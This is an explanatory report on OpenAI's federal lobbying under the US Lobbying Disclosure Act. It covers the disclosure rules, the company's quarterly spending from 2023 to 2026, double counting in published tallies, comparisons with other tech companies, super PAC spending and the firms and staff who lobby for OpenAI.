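# OpenAI's Federal Lobbying Spending and Washington Presence

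## What US law makes OpenAI disclose about its lobbying

OpenAI lobbies the US federal government through its own employees and through outside law and lobbying firms. Since late 2023 it has reported this work under the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA), a 1995 law that requires organisations and firms to register their lobbying of Congress and the federal executive branch and to report on it every three months. OpenAI's reported spending rose from $260,000 in 2023 to about $2.99 million in 2025. The Act's definitions, and how the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House interpret them, determine what those figures include.

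The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Registration and Disclosure* explains that Congress amended the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 2007 to require fuller and more frequent disclosure. The Clerk of the House of Representatives and the Secretary of the Senate receive the filings, review them and publish them online. They cannot enforce the Act, which is the job of the US Attorney for the District of Columbia. They also cannot write binding rules, so their current *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives their interpretation of the Act but lacks the force of law.

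### Who has to register

What OpenAI must disclose depends almost entirely on who counts as a "lobbyist". A person is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and they spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client on lobbying over any three months. A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on the client's behalf, about the federal matters that the Act lists. Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the President and Vice President, everyone in the Executive Office of the President, the top five ranks of executive appointees, political appointees known as Schedule C employees, and generals and admirals. Most career civil servants are not covered, so a company can try to persuade a career official at an agency without making a lobbying contact. Asking for a meeting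 and answering a subpoena don't count as lobbying contacts either.

Lobbying activities include lobbying contacts and the research, planning and coordination behind them. The contact test helps determine whose names appear in a filing, and this wider category determines how much spending is reported.

An organisation must register once it employs at least one lobbyist and expects to spend more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm registers separately for each client that pays it more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. Both thresholds date from January 2025 and are adjusted for inflation. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate give an example of lobbying work that doesn't require registration. One lawyer at a firm spends 15 percent of her time for a client on lobbying and contacts officials, while a colleague spends 25 percent and contacts no officials. Neither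 is a lobbyist, so the firm need not register for that client however much it earns.

The Act's registration and quarterly reports do not cover state lobbying, paid advertising that urges voters to contact their representatives, or election spending through super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates) and state committees. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) describes the regional staff OpenAI has hired to lobby state governments. Election spending through state committees prompted OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026) in California.

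### OpenAI's first registration

OpenAI was dealing with Washington well before it registered to lobby. In June 2023, Politico Pro's *Companies leaping into AI lobbying fray* reported that the company had not yet registered but planned to hire a chief congressional lobbyist. Meanwhile, much of the work fell to its chief executive, Sam Altman, whose visits and testimony shaped the regulatory debate for a time, according to the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*. The law firm DLA Piper helped Altman prepare for a Senate hearing in May 2023. A spokesperson for the firm confirmed to Politico, in *The law firm acting as OpenAI's sherpa in Washington*, that it gave OpenAI "strategic advice" but would not say what OpenAI paid. Such advice does not by itself trigger registration. A firm has to register when it contacts officials for a client or reasonably expects to.

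OpenAI may also have engaged in lobbying as tax law defines it. Wiggers (2024), in *Request for OpenAI Inc. lobbying activities*, asked the federal government for records about the lobbying expenditures that OpenAI's nonprofit reported on its tax returns for 2020 through 2023. Tax law counts state lobbying and some other activities that the LDA leaves out, so an organization can report lobbying expenditures on its tax returns before it registers federally without the two records conflicting.

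OpenAI's federal lobbying began in October 2023, but the public could first read about it in November. The company's own registration, in the name of OpenAI OpCo, LLC, took effect on 3 October. The Act gives a registrant 45 days to file, counted from the day it hires or retains someone to make lobbying contacts, or from that person's second contact if that comes earlier. *OpenAI registers to lobby* (Oprysko, Fuchs and colleagues, 2023) reported the filings as new on 17 November, 45 days after the effective date. The filings had Chan Park, the first in-house lobbyist, at work since 3 October and DLA Piper since 2 October. The filing lag explains why some secondary accounts put the start in November, including Legis1, a site that follows lobbying. Bloomberg Law has DLA Piper starting in October.

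There was a similar lag with the next firm OpenAI hired, Akin Gump. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2023) took effect on 21 November, and the firm signed it on 22 December. It is a typical registration, the form (officially LD-1) that opens a lobbying relationship. It names the client and four lobbyists, lists the government posts that three of them had held, and gives three codes for broad subject areas. For specific issues, Akin Gump wrote one line: "Legislation and regulation related to artificial intelligence." The form gives no dollar amounts, which first appear in the first quarterly report.

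### Deadlines, rounding and corrections

Quarterly reports (form LD-2) are due 20 days after the end of March, June, September and December, or on the next business day if that date is not one. The Clerk of the House and the Secretary of the Senate cannot grant extensions. OpenAI must file for every quarter in which it is registered, even if it did no lobbying. Twice a year, the company and each of its lobbyists must also report political contributions; the Clerk's *Notices and Announcements* (2026) set 30 July as the deadline for the first half of 2026. These reports cover gifts of $200 or more to federal candidates, party committees and politicians' leadership committees, as well as payments for events that honour officials and donations to inaugural committees. A company's gifts to a super PAC are not among the items covered.

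Registrants round any quarterly sum of $5,000 or more to the nearest $10,000, so a firm with $5,700 of income reports $10,000. Rounding changes a quarterly figure by at most $5,000, which can seriously distort the amount reported for a small contract but hardly matters for a company reporting several hundred thousand dollars.

The way the company calculates its figure creates more uncertainty. The Act requires a good-faith estimate but does not specify an accounting method. One organisation might track the share of staff time spent on lobbying and apply that share to its budget. Another might report the full cost of its Washington office plus whatever it spent on lobbying elsewhere. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate accept both methods, so two companies that did identical work could report quite different sums. The investigative newsroom ProPublica also cautions that some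 organisations wrongly include other expenses, such as state lobbying or other legal work.

A registrant corrects a mistake by refiling the quarter's report and ticking a box that marks it as an amendment. A yearly total should count the amended report in place of the original. A registrant that knowingly fails to fix a defective filing within 60 days of official notice risks a civil fine of up to $200,000. One that knowingly and corruptly breaks the Act risks up to five years in prison.

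### Payments to outside firms

A company with in-house lobbyists must include its payments to outside lobbying firms in its own total. The Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate say that they have consistently read the Act to require this, and that the total covers "all payments to retained lobby firms or outside entities", whether or not the payee files its own reports. The outside firms report the same money as income from the client, so adding their income to the company's total counts the outside work twice.

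Extending one of the officers' examples shows the size of the error. A trade association spends $10,000 on its own staff's lobbying and pays an outside firm $7,000. It reports the $17,000 total as $20,000 after rounding, and the firm reports its $7,000 as $10,000. Adding the two reports gives $30,000 for $17,000 worth of lobbying.

The rule also allows a rough check of any company's filings, since its total for a quarter should exceed the combined fees that its outside firms report. If it doesn't, either the company has left something out or an estimate is inaccurate. Although a company's spending total includes outside firms, its list of lobbyists covers only its own employees. Each firm lists its lobbyists on its own report.

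The company total also includes the share of trade-association dues that the association spends on lobbying, and the time of people who are not lobbyists. The dues have been relevant to OpenAI since 2024, when it joined the software industry's trade group, as reported in Semafor's *OpenAI to join Washington lobbying group BSA The Software Alliance*. For staff time, the officers give the example of a chief executive who flies to Washington to see a covered official about a contract. The air fare and part of the executive's salary count, although the executive does too little lobbying to be named. By the same logic, the cost of a lobbying trip by Altman belongs in OpenAI's total, even though OpenAI need not name him.

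The form offers three accounting methods. Method A uses the LDA's own definitions. Method B, for charities, and Method C, for businesses and trade associations, let the filer report the lobbying total it calculates under the tax code. Under all three methods, a company must include its expenses for outside lobbying firms. The *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2009) states this rule most fully under Method A, where it put into writing what the officers had long told filers verbally about organisations' expenses. The current guidance also states the rule elsewhere without limiting it to one method.

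Method A excludes state lobbying and "grassroots" lobbying, meaning appeals to the public to press officials. Methods B and C include both, and the filer may not subtract them. These two tax methods also cover fewer executive-branch officials, a trade-off that the law firm Wiley explained to clients in *Now Is the Time to Consider Changes to the Method* (2010). A filer that chooses a tax method must keep to it for the whole calendar year. OpenAI OpCo is a business, so its practical choice is between A and C, and line 14 of each report shows which one it used. Its total would cover only federal lobbying under Method A but could also include state lobbying under Method C, so comparing a Method C total with that of a Method A company would mislead.

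### OpenAI's report for the fourth quarter of 2025

OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026) covers October to December 2025. Nicole Diaz signed it for the company on 20 January 2026, the day it was due. The first page lists OpenAI OpCo, LLC as both registrant and client, because a company that employs its own lobbyists counts as its own client. The only sum in the report is $890,000 in lobbying expenses, on line 13. The form does not break this down by salaries, overhead and outside firms, or by subject, so readers cannot tell from it how much OpenAI spent lobbying on copyright, for example.

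A separate page follows for each issue code, the three-letter label for a broad subject. OpenAI used three.

| Issue code | Specific issues, as OpenAI entered them | Bodies contacted | Lobbyists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPI (computer industry) | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright | Senate, House, White House Office | Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park, Matt Rimkunas |
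| CPT (copyright, patent and trademark) | Artificial intelligence, copyright | Senate, House | Dorn, Rimkunas |
| SCI (science and technology) | Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, privacy | Senate, House, White House Office, Commerce Department, Labor Department | Dorn, Oswald, Park, Rimkunas |

The column for specific issues is the weakest part of the form. Filers must give bill numbers where their lobbying concerns a bill, and the Clerk of the House and Secretary of the Senate want each entry to be clear enough for the public to identify the specific issue from it alone. OpenAI listed topics but no bills. Its lobbyists may have discussed no particular bill that quarter, or the entries may fall short of the standard; the form doesn't show which. Other companies give more detail. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter*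 (2026) found that Anthropic, a rival AI developer, had listed Defense Department procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy" for the first quarter of 2026, subjects at the centre of its dispute with the Pentagon. OpenAI's entries for the same quarter were again broad: AI and copyright, cybersecurity, cloud computing and infrastructure. Even a precise entry wouldn't show whether the company wants a bill passed, changed or stopped, because the form has no line for that.

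The report lists the institutions OpenAI's lobbyists contacted, but not the individuals. It shows that they approached the Labor Department, for example, but not whom they spoke to, when or how often, and one email would produce the same entry as three months of meetings. Readers also can't tell from the report whether OpenAI raised copyright at the White House. The copyright page lists only the two houses of Congress, but copyright also appears on the computer-industry page, which includes the White House Office among the bodies contacted.

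The four people named are the OpenAI employees who met the legal definition of a lobbyist and were active in the quarter. The list leaves out employees who lobby for less than a fifth of their time, and all outside lobbyists. Next to each name is a space for "covered official positions", a legal category of government posts. All four spaces are blank, although Park spent eight years working in Congress, including as a lawyer for the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to Oprysko and colleagues. A registrant has to give a lobbyist's covered positions from the previous 20 years only when it first lists that person for a client, and can leave the space blank after that. To find out who came to OpenAI from government, a reader has to check the filing in which each name first appears.

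## How much OpenAI has spent, and how to add it up

OpenAI reported spending $7.23 million on federal lobbying from October 2023, when the lobbying began, to the end of June 2026. This figure is the sum of the quarterly totals that OpenAI OpCo, LLC reports for itself. It excludes the reports filed by outside lobbying firms because the company's totals should already include what OpenAI paid those firms.

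| Quarter | Company total | Change from previous quarter | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2023 | $260,000 | – | – |
| Q1 2024 | $340,000 | +31% | – |
| Q2 2024 | $480,000 | +41% | – |
| Q3 2024 | $430,000 | −10% | – |
| Q4 2024 | $510,000 | +19% | +96% |
| Q1 2025 | $560,000 | +10% | +65% |
| Q2 2025 | $620,000 | +11% | +29% |
| Q3 2025 | $920,000 | +48% | +114% |
| Q4 2025 | $890,000 | −3% | +75% |
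| Q1 2026 | $1,020,000 | +15% | +82% |
| Q2 2026 | $1,200,000 | +18% | +94% |

OpenAI's own report lists $890,000 for the fourth quarter of 2025, and Legis1 also gives $920,000 for the third quarter. Axios rounds the company's total for the first quarter of 2026 to $1 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, puts OpenAI's total for the first half of 2026 at $2.22 million. Subtracting the second quarter's $1.2 million gives a more exact first-quarter figure of $1.02 million.

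The figures for the older quarters are less well checked. Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025* summarises a tally by Issue One, a bipartisan political reform group, that puts OpenAI's 2025 spending at just under $3 million, up roughly 70 percent. That fits the table's annual sums of $1.76 million and $2.99 million, but it can't confirm how the 2024 spending was divided among the quarters. An amended report would also replace the figure shown here, although any amendment that left the annual sums intact must have been small.

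OpenAI's spending has fallen twice, in the third quarter of 2024 and the fourth quarter of 2025. The second drop was $30,000 as reported, or between $20,000 and $40,000 before rounding, which changes each figure by at most $5,000. The filings don't show why spending fell. Axios wrote in April 2026 that OpenAI's and Anthropic's numbers had "inched up quarter by quarter". That fairly describes the trend, but OpenAI's figure fell at the end of 2025. The drop was too small to suggest a retreat from lobbying, and spending passed $1 million in the next quarter.

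OpenAI's report for July to September 2026 was due on 20 October. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), the Project On Government Oversight's review of that quarter's filings, gives a headline figure of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia combined. OpenAI's share can't be reliably separated from that total, so the table stops at June. The company's third-quarter figure is on line 13 of its own report.

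### How fast the spending has grown

OpenAI's reported lobbying spending rose nearly sevenfold, from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, but OpenAI was registered for only the last quarter of 2023. Four quarters at that rate would have cost $1.04 million, and the 2024 total was about 1.7 times that. Spending rose another 70 percent in 2025, so with 2023 adjusted to a full year, it grew at about the same pace in both years.

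Annualising the fourth quarter of 2023 may understate what a normal year would have cost, because OpenAI was just starting to lobby and had a single in-house lobbyist. Comparing fourth quarters avoids estimating a full year for 2023 but starts from the same low base. By that measure, spending rose 96 percent in the year to the end of 2024 and 75 percent in the year to the end of 2025. Neither method supports the claim that spending exploded in 2024 and then slowed.

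Growth then picked up. OpenAI spent $2.22 million in the first half of 2026, 88 percent more than the $1.18 million it spent in the first half of 2025. Digi.no describes this increase as "nearly doubled". Over the whole period, quarterly spending rose 4.6-fold, an average of about 17 percent a quarter, which means it doubled roughly every 14 months.

The increase in 2025 also came largely from one jump of $300,000 between the second and third quarters, by far the biggest rise in the series. If OpenAI had kept spending at its second-quarter rate for the rest of that year, the annual increase would have been 38 percent instead of 70. Percentages calculated from a single quarter therefore depend heavily on whether that quarter came before or after the jump.

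### Counting the same money twice

OpenAI reported spending $5.01 million on federal lobbying from 2023 to 2025. That total includes the roughly $2.05 million that its outside firms reported as income from OpenAI over the same period, which leaves about $2.96 million for OpenAI's own staff and other lobbying costs. Adding up every filing that names OpenAI counts the firms' income twice and gives about $7.06 million, which is 41 percent too high.

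This correction assumes that OpenAI followed the rule on outside payments. If it wrongly left those payments out of its totals, $7.06 million would be the better figure. The company's totals are well above the outside fees, which is consistent with including them but doesn't prove that OpenAI did.

Legis1 appears to have counted outside firms' fees twice. It puts OpenAI's spending at $5.33 million from the start of its lobbying through the third quarter of 2025, which is $1.21 million more than the company totals of $4.12 million for that period. Legis1 also lists $600,000 for DLA Piper and $590,000 for Akin Gump, a total of $1.19 million, which accounts for all but $20,000 of the difference. The site describes the $920,000 for the third quarter as spending on "in-house lobbying", which could lead readers to add the outside firms' fees to it.

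POGO's $7.5 million looks like the same error on a larger scale. POGO says the three companies' combined spending was 23 percent higher than in the second quarter of 2026, which implies a second-quarter sum of about $6.1 million. The companies' own totals for that quarter were $1.2 million for OpenAI, $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.25 million for Nvidia. These add up to $4.42 million, about $1.7 million less than the implied sum. An earlier version of POGO's article gave the increase as 22 percent, which makes the gap slightly wider.

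The gap equals 38 percent of the three company totals. The share is similar for OpenAI alone, whose outside fees for 2023 to 2025 equal 41 percent of its own total.

A comparison over a longer period points the same way. POGO says the three companies have spent about $37 million since the beginning of 2024. Their totals for 2025 and the first half of 2026 add up to about $19.3 million. OpenAI's and Nvidia's totals for 2024 add roughly $2.5 million, and POGO's own third-quarter figure adds $7.5 million, for a total of about $29 million. Anthropic would have had to spend nearly $8 million in 2024 to make up the difference, but it began lobbying only in March of that year and spent $3.1 million in all of 2025.

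Double counting is the most likely explanation, but this is an inference. POGO attributes its numbers to a "review of new disclosures", which could describe more than one way of adding them up, and it may have included filings by related companies. If outside fees were the same share of the total in both quarters, correcting for double counting would put the three companies' third-quarter spending at about $5.4 million. The growth rate would not change, because double counting would inflate both figures in the comparison by the same proportion.

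### OpenAI beside other companies

Companies' spending can be compared only by using each company's own reported total for the same months. The 2025 figures below come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg, for the five larger companies, and from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) for Anthropic. The figures for the first half of 2026 come from Digi.no for Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. Those for Meta and Nvidia combine first-quarter amounts, which Tech Oversight (2026) republished from Issue One, with second-quarter amounts from Axios and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026).

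| Company | 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI | First half of 2026 | Multiple of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29m | 8.8 | $13.1m | 5.9 |
| Amazon | $17.89m | 6.0 | – | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | $13.10m | 4.4 | about $6.5m | 2.9 |
| Microsoft | $9.36m | 3.1 | about $5m | 2.3 |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | 1.6 | $2.6m | 1.1 |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | 1.0 | $3.53m | 1.6 |
| OpenAI | $2.99m | 1.0 | $2.22m | 1.0 |

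OpenAI still spends little on lobbying compared with large technology companies. Meta spent more in the average month of 2025 than OpenAI did in the first half of that year. Amazon, which Issue One's 2026 tallies leave out, spent $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, nearly five times OpenAI's total, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). These companies also have more issues to lobby on. Axios lists content moderation, digital taxes, trade and online safety among their interests, so their totals are a poor measure of how much they spend on AI lobbying.

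The gap is closing because OpenAI's spending is growing while most of the others' is not. In the first half of 2026, Meta spent almost exactly half of its 2025 total, and Google and Microsoft spent about what they had in previous years. Anthropic is the exception. It and OpenAI spent about the same in 2025, since a difference of about $100,000 is too small to mean much when companies can choose how to calculate their totals, but in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent 59 percent more than OpenAI.

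Nvidia's lobbying budget grew about sevenfold in 2025 and then levelled off, which let the AI developers catch up. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) is right about Anthropic, which outspent Nvidia in the second quarter of 2026. But the article reports that OpenAI spent $50,000 less than Nvidia that quarter, so the headline is right about OpenAI only if its spending is combined with Anthropic's.

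Figures listed under related company names, such as Google and Alphabet, can also measure different things. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios reports $3.57 million for Google and $2.69 million for Microsoft, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet and about $3 million for Microsoft. Issue One may be adding reports from other subsidiaries or outside firms' income, but its figures for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia match those from other sources. The table uses the lower series for both Google and Microsoft. Doubling Google's first-half total gives about $13 million, close to Alphabet's 2025 total, which suggests that at least those two figures are measured the same way.

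### Reading the industry tallies

Issue One publishes a tally of tech companies' lobbying spending after most filing deadlines, and much of the press coverage draws on it, but the set of companies changes. Minkin (2025) covered seven companies, which spent a combined $50 million in the first nine months of 2025. The full-year tally of $71 million covered eight, and the 2026 editions cover eleven along with trade associations. Subtracting $50 million from $71 million therefore doesn't give "Big Tech" spending for the fourth quarter, because the two totals cover different groups.

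The July 2026 analysis contains a more serious error in its subheading, which places $41.8 million of spending between April and June. The text gives the same sum for January to June. The text is correct, because the second-quarter amounts that Issue One lists total about $21.5 million, and $41.8 million over six months works out to the $230,000 a day in the title. Relying on the subheading would nearly double the industry's spending for that quarter. The total also rose by $740,000 when a late filing from TikTok's US joint venture appeared on the Senate's website.

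Fortune (2026) makes a smaller error about the first quarter, attributing $20 million to eleven companies. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) describes that figure as the combined spending of the companies and their trade associations. Adding company and association spending together can count some members' dues twice. The effect is minor for the two associations in the July analysis, TechNet and NetChoice, which spent $440,000 and $60,000 in the second quarter, together about 2 percent of the total.

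According to the July analysis, which should be read with care, the same group of companies and associations spent about $3.7 million more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, a 10 percent rise. OpenAI contributed $1.04 million of that increase, although it made up only about 5 percent of total spending. Anthropic nearly tripled its spending, adding a little over $2 million. Together the two AI developers account for most of the net increase, and spending by the rest of the group barely grew.

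Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million from clients in 2025 for work related to AI, including $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, up 38 percent from a year earlier. Dividing OpenAI's $2.99 million by that annual total does not give its share of AI lobbying, because the $2.99 million covers the company's lobbying on all subjects.

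### Political money outside the federal total

State lobbying is the first large gap. States run their own disclosure systems, so getting a national figure to compare with the $2.99 million requires collecting OpenAI's reports state by state. If OpenAI reports under Method C, adding the state figures to its federal total could count some state lobbying twice.

Election spending by state committees is also separate. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) filed a statement in California connected with the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a committee whose registered name identifies OpenAI as a sponsor. The form lists $61 billion next to OpenAI Global, LLC, the parent that holds 99 percent of OpenAI OpCo. This figure appears to be the parent's investment in the company, and it does not indicate how much OpenAI gave the committee.

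OpenAI's total leaves out part of what trade associations spend on lobbying. It should include only OpenAI's own share of spending by a group such as BSA. Other members pay the rest, which appears in their totals even when the association argues for something OpenAI wants.

The biggest sums are in elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that backs and opposes candidates over AI policy. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (Stan, 2026) reports that he told staff in autumn 2026 that there were no plans for a second gift of the same size. The first gift is about three and a half times everything OpenAI reported spending on federal lobbying through June 2026, but it doesn't belong in a total of company spending because it was an executive's donation.

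Published totals often combine corporate and personal money. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million in gifts to industry-affiliated super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. It names OpenAI, Anthropic, Altman, Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz as donors, but its total doesn't separate the companies' money from the individuals'. Months earlier, Tech Oversight had put the industry's super PAC giving at more than $190 million, so the two counts must cover different sets of donors. Neither total shows how much OpenAI itself gave.

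Fundraising totals also include money that has not yet been spent. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future and a second network, Public First, spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on a single House race in New York, for or against the losing candidate Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and reported $34 million in cash on hand. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog group alleges breaks federal disclosure rules.

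## Who lobbies for OpenAI, and its Washington office

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had four federal lobbyists on its own staff, and in early 2026 it was paying four outside firms. Many more employees work on policy, communications and government sales without having to register as lobbyists. Since May 2026 the company has had its own Washington office, which has more space for product demonstrations than for desks.

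### How to trace the lobbyists

A lobbying firm's registration lists only its first lobbyists for a client. The firm uses its quarterly reports to add people who join later and remove those who have stopped lobbying for the client. A complete list of OpenAI's lobbyists therefore requires every firm's registration and quarterly reports, plus OpenAI's own.

The firms don't all use the same name for their client. Akin Gump registered to lobby for "OpenAI OpCo, LLC" and Miller Strategies for "OpenAI", so a search for the full company name can miss Miller Strategies, the firm that earns the most. The OpenAI page on Congress.wiki, a site that compiles filings, shows only one firm, Mercury Public Affairs, and lists one of its lobbyists twice, as Jonathan and Jon Pyatt. ProPublica's *Lobbying Relationship*, which covers DLA Piper's work for OpenAI, warns about such duplicates and adds that the people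 listed may no longer be on the account.

Firms can also get their lobbyists' former government posts wrong. In a report for another client, a carbon storage company, Mercury Public Affairs (2025) listed Cheri Bustos's former position as "2013-2023 US Senate", but she was a Democratic member of the House in those years. A lobbyist whose entry is blank may still have political connections, since the form doesn't cover campaign work, fundraising or jobs in state government.

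### The outside firms

The table lists the firms in the order they started. The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, compiled the fee figures for a profile of Sam Altman.

| Firm | Registration took effect | Lobbyists and former government posts | Fees, 2023–2025 | Fees, Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLA Piper | 2 October 2023 | Tony Samp (senior policy adviser to Senator Martin Heinrich; earlier a House aide to Heinrich and Nick Lampson); Steven Phillips (none listed) | $590,000 | $50,000 |
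| Akin Gump | 21 November 2023 | Ed Pagano (Obama White House liaison to the Senate; chief of staff to Senator Patrick Leahy); Reginald Babin (chief counsel to Senator Chuck Schumer); Casey Higgins (policy assistant and trade counsel to Speaker Paul Ryan); Hans Rickhoff (none listed) | $640,000 | $80,000 |
| Hogan Lovells | 11 January 2024 | Norm Coleman (US senator, 2003–2009) | $20,000 | – |
| Miller Strategies | 11 November 2024 | Jeffrey Miller (none listed); Jonathan Hiler (legislative affairs director for Vice President Mike Pence; legislative director for Tom Cotton) | $680,000 | $150,000 |
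| Mercury Public Affairs | Probably spring 2025 | Cheri Bustos (US representative); Nicholas Bustos (none listed); Jonathan Pyatt | $120,000 | $50,000 |

Mercury most likely began lobbying for OpenAI in 2025. That date is inferred from the order of its filings on Congress.wiki, which shows a registration followed by reports for the second, third and fourth quarters and then a first quarter. Mercury was still earning fees in early 2026.

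DLA Piper's fee is also slightly uncertain. Legis1 put the firm's income from OpenAI at $600,000 by September 2025, $10,000 more than the Revolving Door Project gives for the period to December. At least one figure must be wrong.

DLA Piper's filings are more specific about legislation than most. ProPublica found four bills named in them, including the CREATE AI Act, which Samp's former employer, Heinrich, sponsored. Samp's time in Heinrich's office would help him lobby on the bill, but the filings don't show whether he contacted Heinrich or his staff about it.

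Akin Gump's team had connections to both parties. When it began work, Democrats held the Senate, where Pagano and Babin had spent much of their careers. Babin had left the office of Schumer, the Senate majority leader, the year before. Republicans held the House, where Higgins had held posts going back to 2009, according to Akin Gump.

OpenAI's contract with Hogan Lovells was much smaller. Hogan Lovells' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) names one lobbyist, Coleman, a former Republican senator from Minnesota. Coleman signed the form on 8 March, 57 days after the registration took effect. The filing limit is 45 days, so the firm appears to have filed late, unless the March form amended an earlier one.

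Miller Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2024) took effect six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. OpenAI may well have wanted a firm with Republican connections for the new administration, and Hiler's record fits that explanation because every post listed for him was with a Republican. But the effective date doesn't show when OpenAI and the firm began talking, or whether OpenAI would have hired it if Trump had lost. The form also contains no information about Miller's own political ties, because he had no government post to declare.

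Miller Strategies quickly became OpenAI's most expensive lobbying firm. It earned $680,000 over at most five quarters, an average of at least $136,000 a quarter. Akin Gump and DLA Piper averaged about $71,000 and $66,000 a quarter, respectively, over nine quarters.

The four fees for the first quarter of 2026 add up to $330,000. Oprysko (2026), in *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*, gives the same total, so a fifth firm can't have had a sizeable contract. Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) puts the total for the first half of the year at $660,000, so OpenAI must have paid its firms another $330,000 in the second quarter.

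OpenAI relies less on outside lobbying firms than it used to. Assuming that the company's totals include the firms' fees, as they should, outside firms accounted for 41 percent of its lobbying spending from 2023 to 2025 and about 30 percent in the first half of 2026. On the same assumption, almost all of the recent growth in OpenAI's spending has been in the cost of its own staff, trade association dues and other expenses. Anthropic's share for outside firms in the first half of 2026 was 44 percent, according to the Revolving Door Project's figures.

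### The in-house lobbyists

Chan Park was OpenAI's only in-house lobbyist at the end of 2023. He had been senior director of congressional affairs at Microsoft, according to Bloomberg Law, and before that worked for the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy. He now leads the Washington office.

Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, two former aides to Republican senator Lindsey Graham, joined him around the end of 2024. The Washington Examiner's *OpenAI expands DC numbers as they expect friendlier reception by Trump administration* describes them as part of an effort to win over sceptics in Congress with arguments about competition from China. The fourth in-house lobbyist, Justin Oswald, was chief of staff to Grace Meng, a Democratic representative from New York, according to Legis1.

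Legis1 describes Rimkunas as Graham's former deputy chief of staff and Dorn as a former Senate Foreign Relations Committee staff member. It calls Park a former general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee, while Oprysko and colleagues call him an attorney there. These differences are a good reason to prefer the posts OpenAI declared when it first listed each person.

These four names come from OpenAI's report for the end of 2025, which predates a round of hiring in 2026. In April, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Some of them may now be federal lobbyists for OpenAI, but not everyone who works in "lobbying and policy" meets the legal definition of a lobbyist. Those who do should be named in the company's quarterly reports for 2026.

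### Why most of the policy staff don't register

Park and the other in-house lobbyists are a small part of OpenAI's global affairs operation. The operation had three people worldwide at the start of 2023 and 35 by the time of a Financial Times report, summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Bolsters Lobbying Arm Amid Regulatory Pressure*. OpenAI was aiming for 50 by the end of the year in which the report appeared. The Washington policy team was smaller. It had tripled to 12, according to a Politico article that the Washington Examiner summarised around the end of 2024. If four of the 12 were registered lobbyists, the other eight would not have appeared on the company's filings.

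Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, joined in April 2024. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024) described him as a big name in tech policy, business strategy and political messaging. Axios calls him OpenAI's "top lobbyist", but he is not one of the four people on the company's list for the end of 2025. A Revolving Door Project profile cites a March 2025 Axios report that he had been at the White House to discuss a memo on OpenAI's priorities.

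OpenAI may have lawfully left him off the list, because an executive who runs a worldwide team could easily fall below the Act's threshold of 20 percent of working time spent on lobbying. Only OpenAI's own records could confirm this.

Others don't register because they have little or no contact with covered officials. OpenAI recruited Liz Bourgeois to lead policy communications, and Axios' *Scoop* (2024) identified her as the company's first communications hire based in Washington. The job advertised in OpenAI's *US External Affairs Associate, Global Affairs* involves working with civil society, researchers and community leaders, including "trusted validators" who can help communities understand AI. This work can build support for OpenAI's positions without any lobbying contacts. A job like the one in OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* is much more likely to require registration.

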